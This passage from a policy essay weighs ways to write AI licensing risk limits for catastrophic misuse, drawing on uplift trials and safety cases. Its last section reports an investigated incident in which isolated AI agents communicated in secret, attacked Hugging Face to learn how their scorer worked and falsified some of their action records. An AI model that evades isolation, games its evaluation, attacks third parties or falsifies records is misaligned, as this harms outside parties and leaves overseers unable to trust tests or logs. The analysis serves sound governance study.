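Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no evidence that AI helped novices finish the sequence, but its results are consistent with AI either reducing their success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

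The main problem was that few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group reached more of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the count of nine completed sequences does, but it is weaker evidence than a planned test would provide because they chose the analysis after seeing the main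 results.

The result applies to the models of mid-2025 and to novices with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case for newer models or more capable users. They supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain them.

The trial also provided a rare check on elicited estimates of uplift. Specialists and forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, both of which were too high. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs*, the experienced forecasters were more accurate than the specialists, and most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak after seeing the results. Respondents also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift,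 a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. The trial did not test that relationship, which is another judgement.

### Measured and elicited inputs

| Work | Measured | Elicited or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | AI benchmark scores; some incident data for the baseline | How AI changes all four factors |
| Anterola and colleagues | Success in a simulated network attack; survey data behind total cybercrime costs | Extra attacks, harm by type of attack, effect of restricting access |
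| GovAI's worm survey | Historical cases that informed the questions | Probability of a $10 billion attack and expected damages |
| Williams and colleagues | AI scores on a virology test | Probability of an epidemic, effects of AI and safeguards |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices' success with and without AI | None in the main comparison; the trial leaves out the number of attackers, attempts and harm |

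None of the researchers in the table measured how many people would attempt a catastrophic attack or how often, so a regulator who wanted to use the trial would have to combine it with judgements about both. Suppose she accepts the specialists' baseline of 0.3 percent a year and assumes that AI multiplies novices' overall chance of success by 1.42, the figure Hong and colleagues estimated for a single task. If novices account for a fifth of the baseline risk, AI adds 0.3 percent × 0.2 × 0.42, or about 2.5 in 10,000 a year, which exceeds the example limit. If they account for a twentieth, AI adds about 0.6 in 10,000 a year, which is within the limit. The same laboratory result can therefore lead to either decision, depending on novices' share of the baseline risk, which none of these researchers measured.

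## What the objections mean for an AI licensing limit

An authority that licensed AI systems could write its risk limit in at least five ways. The objections to attack probabilities apply much more strongly to some versions than to others, because each version requires the authority to know something different about attackers.

| Form of limit | Example of a rule | What the authority must know about attackers |
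|---|---|---|
| Absolute annual probability | The probability of a mass-casualty attack must stay below 1 in 1,000 a year | How often they try and how often they succeed |
| Increase over a baseline | The system must not double an attacker's chance of success | How well they would do without it |
| Specified attacker | A novice with a set budget must succeed in fewer than 1 percent of attempts | Which attackers are worth planning for |
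| Capability or severity trigger | A system that passes a given test needs extra safeguards | Which abilities they lack |
| Reasoned judgement | The applicant must show that the risk is low | Whatever the applicant's argument relies on |

Writers on AI often draw on nuclear history, but mostly on weapons and accidents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works and sorted them into four subjects: the early development of a technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but compares reactor meltdowns with a takeover by AI systems. Applying the Commission's objections about sabotage to AI misuse is therefore an inference, based on the fact that in both cases a person decides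 whether to start the sequence of events.

### An invented application

Suppose an AI system raises attackers' chance of success in each attempted mass-casualty attack from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent. The limit is an annual probability of 0.001.

| Attempts a year | Annual probability without the system | Annual probability with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | Pass |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | Fail |
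| 10 | About 0.01 | About 0.02 | Fail |

The result depends on whether attackers try more or less than once every two years, and the frequency of attempts is the input the authority can measure least well. Better testing would rarely change the result. If the applicant showed that the chance of success was really 0.15 percent, the result would change only if attackers try between about 0.5 and 0.67 times a year. In the bottom row, the risk is ten times the limit even without the system, so the authority would have to refuse even a system that gave attackers no help.

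### An annual probability

Advocates of a numerical risk limit can accept this arithmetic and still want the figure. If an applicant writes down "one attempt every ten years", intelligence officers can dispute that assumption more easily than a company's bare claim that the risk is acceptable. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company that has already spent heavily on a system to adopt a conveniently optimistic view of its risk.

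Advocates also want to compare AI with other industries, but the comparison gives limited guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an event that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. An authority could therefore find a precedent for almost any limit in that range.

Opponents object that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and make an estimate look more exact than it is, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns. An applicant who reports a risk of 0.0008 appears to meet a limit of 0.001, but if the attempt rate could be ten times higher or lower, the risk could be anywhere from 0.00008 to 0.008. Opponents also distrust estimates that the applicant produces. A company that halves each of three inputs that are multiplied together may be able to defend each change,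 but its estimate falls to an eighth of what it should be.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows which parts of such an estimate an authority could check. Clymer and colleagues consider an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm, and estimate the annual risk by multiplying the expected number of attempts, the average chance of success and the damage per success. The average chance of success depends on how long attackers are willing to work and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. Testers record how long they take to get past the assistant's safeguards, and Clymer and colleagues add this to the time an attacker needs. For example, an attacker using an assistant without safeguards might have a 4 percent chance of success after 60 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 90 days, he needs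 150 days to reach the same 4 percent. If only a quarter of attackers would persist that long and the rest fail, the average chance falls to 1 percent.

An authority could repeat the safeguard tests, but it has no similar way to check the estimated number of attempts, which comes from expert judgement and multiplies the whole result. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that the assistant does not affect how many people make an attempt, whereas *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that AI's help with planning could increase both the number of capable attackers and the number of attempts.

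The simplest way to game an annual limit is therefore to assume few attempts. The authority could prevent this by setting one attempt rate, or a range of rates, for all applicants. This would suit what each side knows because, as Koessler and colleagues note, governments have intelligence about malicious actors while companies know more about their systems. They also suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the total estimate.

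An official rate would make applications comparable, but an authority that set it ten times too low could license systems that carry ten times the permitted risk. A range would reflect the uncertainty better. In the invented case, the applicant would pass without an agreed figure if every defensible rate were below one attempt in two years. For rare attacks, the range will often be too wide to show whether an applicant meets the limit.

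### An increase over a baseline

In the invented case, the system doubles the chance of success per attempt in all three rows, so a rule against doubling gives the same result whatever the attempt rate. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* argues more generally that marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk.

But the doubling rule gives a stable answer because it leaves out how much risk the system adds. The system adds 0.0001 to the annual probability in the top row and about 0.01 in the bottom row, a hundred times as much. Koessler and colleagues therefore want increases stated in absolute terms, but an absolute increase again depends on the attempt rate.

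The ratio can also leave out part of the increase, because it covers only the chance of success per attempt. If the system doubles that chance and also attracts new attackers, raising the number of attempts from one a year to three, the annual probability rises sixfold, from 0.001 to about 0.006. If some attackers had no chance without AI, their ratio is undefined, and the authority needs an absolute estimate for them.

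Measuring the doubling directly would also be impractical. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 0.2 percent from one of 0.1 percent, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group, and nobody could let them carry out the attack, so researchers have to measure something easier. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks with or without the AI model's help, and specialists grade the plans. A better grade is evidence of uplift, but it doesn't show how much more likely the plan is to succeed.

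Under the framework, uplift is material if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Licensing rules would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof. In the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, according to a pooled estimate with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On that evidence, an applicant would fail if it had to rule out a doubling, but would pass if only proof of a doubling could block the licence. The second rule would reward a company for running a trial too small to detect a doubling.

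Companies could also choose a convenient baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Suppose each new model raises attackers' chance of success by 25 percent over the previous one. No single model would come close to doubling it, but after ten models the chance would be more than nine times as high. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. According to GovAI, some companies' policies let them weaken safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

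An authority can stop this drift by fixing the baseline at a date before modern AI, but testers would then have to recreate conditions that fewer people work under each year.

### A specified attacker

The authority could instead borrow the design basis threat and specify an attacker whom the safeguards must defeat. Clymer and colleagues, for example, define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The limit would then apply to the novice's chance of success if he tries, so the authority wouldn't need to estimate how often people try. Testers can also play the novice to test the safeguards.

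Critics of the Commission would object that choosing the attacker still involves a judgement about likelihood. A company would prefer to be tested against a novice. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* says that developers' thresholds often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, and that tests without experts may underestimate the risk. If the authority writes the specification and publishes its reasons, outsiders can at least argue that the attacker is too weak.

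The limit must also be testable. To show with 95 percent confidence that attackers succeed less than 0.2 percent of the time, testers would have to fail about 1,500 times in a row. Setting the limit on a more frequent step, such as getting past the safeguards at all, is more practical, but someone then has to estimate how likely the attacker is to complete the remaining steps.

An applicant could hire weak testers or give them little reason to try. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are more competent than the average novice, have at least as many resources, receive large payments for success and have no stake in the company. An authority could check most of this from contracts and employment records, or hire its own testers.

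Attackers may also learn from each other after the system's release, so their attempts are not independent, just as two reactor pumps can fail from a common cause. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone publishes a way around the safeguards, and that this would raise every attacker's chance of success from 0.2 to 2 percent. The average chance is then 0.38 percent, almost twice the estimate from tests before release.

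Clymer and colleagues would keep testing after release and require the developer to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit after someone finds a general way around the safeguards. That figure depends on their example values, and they acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to an attack that needs only a few days' help. But an authority could test the speed of the response with unannounced drills.

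### A capability or severity trigger

A capability trigger is the easiest of the five to verify, because the authority can run the same test as the applicant. Koessler and colleagues note that the results are also much less uncertain than risk estimates.

The trigger leaves out how likely an attack is. Koessler and colleagues point out that this can make it too strict, because attackers may not have access to the model or society may have improved its defences. It can also be too lenient if many people want to attack and need only a little help.

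A test may also measure the wrong ability. For biological misuse, Anterola and colleagues distinguish between AI's help with information, which is already large, and its help with completing the whole chain of work, which is small and uncertain. A trigger based on information would apply to current models, while one based on the whole chain might not. They also note that each company decides whether its model has crossed a threshold the company itself set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises a policy that commits to controlled trials to look for "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material.

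An applicant can stay below a trigger by testing the model half-heartedly, for example by giving it fewer tools or less time than a determined attacker would. The European Union's code of practice calls for a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. If the trigger were a 50 percent success rate on some task, a margin of 15 percentage points would require the safeguards once the model reached 35 percent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that companies often leave out such margins.

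A severity trigger would apply to any system whose misuse could cause more than a stated amount of harm, however unlikely that harm is. This can work for a small reactor, but a general-purpose AI system has no known physical limit on the harm it could contribute to. The rule would either cover nearly every advanced system or need a qualification such as "material contribution", which would again require a judgement about probability.

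*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the response to each fixed in advance. This would give a company less room to bargain after seeing a bad result. But expected harm includes probability, so whoever assigns a system to a category must still make a judgement about attackers.

### A judgement without a number

An authority could also ask for a reasoned argument instead of a figure, much as the Commission relies on "reasonable assurance". Several industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

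Describing a risk as "low" in a licence application could hide as much disagreement as the phrase "serious possibility" did in 1951. Without a number, an authority may also find it harder to refuse a company that writes well.

The best reply is that reviewers can learn more from a good argument than from a number. Clymer and colleagues divide their argument into claims that reviewers can challenge separately, for example that the test questions represent what attackers would ask, or that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. An authority can rerun a test or inspect a company's procedures. But the evidence for several of their most important claims is simply "expert assessment", so an applicant could influence the result by choosing experts who are likely to agree with it. The authority could respond by appointing the experts itself and paying a second team to write the case against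 the licence.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* considers it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly. It also notes that some researchers want developers to use safety cases to argue that the probability of a catastrophe is below an acceptable level. For misuse, a safety case of this kind is another form of annual limit, and making it requires the attempt rate.

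### Fraud and routine cyber attacks

Estimating the attempt rate is a much smaller problem for misuse that happens every day. Estimates like those in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* need a baseline without AI. For fraud and routine cyber attacks, that baseline could be based on records from banks, insurers and the police, which the applicant doesn't control.

Suppose a country records 10,000 cases of one kind of fraud in a normal month. If the cases are independent, chance alone will rarely move the total by more than about 200, so a rise of 500 would stand out within a month. The authority would still have to find out whether the licensed system was responsible. It could allow the system's release in some regions first and compare them with the rest, although criminals can work across borders and changes in reporting can be mistaken for changes in crime.

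It should also count all fraud, not just fraud committed with the licensed system. If criminals switch to a competitor's model, the applicant will record less fraud even though the number of victims stays the same. Similarly, hijackings fell in the 1970s while kidnappings rose.

With these precautions, an authority could apply an absolute limit to frequent misuse and tighten the licence after a bad quarter. It can't correct its estimates this way for mass-casualty attacks, because the first clear sign that an estimate was too low might be the attack itself. A good record on fraud wouldn't help much either, since people who commit fraud have different aims and skills from those who would attempt such an attack.

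### Systems that respond to their tests

All five forms rely partly on tests, and a test is informative only if the system behaves the same way during the test as it would in use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) compares AI with nuclear control systems but warns that AI can create paths to failure that standard diagrams of event sequences don't include. A system that also reacts to how people test it would partly resemble an intelligent adversary.

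This concern became more than theoretical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

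About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some also looked for ways to change the record of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all small-scale.

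The agents gathered information and changed their plans, like the attacker in Brown and Cox's example, who does research before choosing a target. They were also wrong about part of what the scorer checked, so a model of their behaviour would have had to include their beliefs as well as the facts. Extending the critique of attack probabilities to such systems is again an inference, which the incident only partly supports.

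The agents were trying to get a better score than they had earned. In a capability test, that would make a system look more dangerous than it is and set off the trigger too early. A system that did worse on purpose would undermine a licence more, but the investigators do not describe one. Falsified records more directly threaten tests of whether a system obeys its restrictions, because they could hide a violation. Clymer and colleagues' 2025 safety case relied partly on the claim that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. An applicant would now need new evidence for that claim.

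The investigation also had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model involved. They relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and those agents made mistakes that took some time to notice. OpenAI selected the transcripts largely by looking for agents that used the shared message board, so the 7 percent figure is not an estimate for its agents in general. The investigators also could not rule out that they had missed more sophisticated falsification.

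Unlike a defender facing terrorists, a licensing authority can run the system again. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A licence could require this access, along with records that the system cannot alter. If testers ran 3,000 trials without seeing any tampering, they could be 95 percent confident that the tampering rate was below 0.1 percent in trials of that kind. That figure would apply to real use only if the system could not distinguish real use from a trial.
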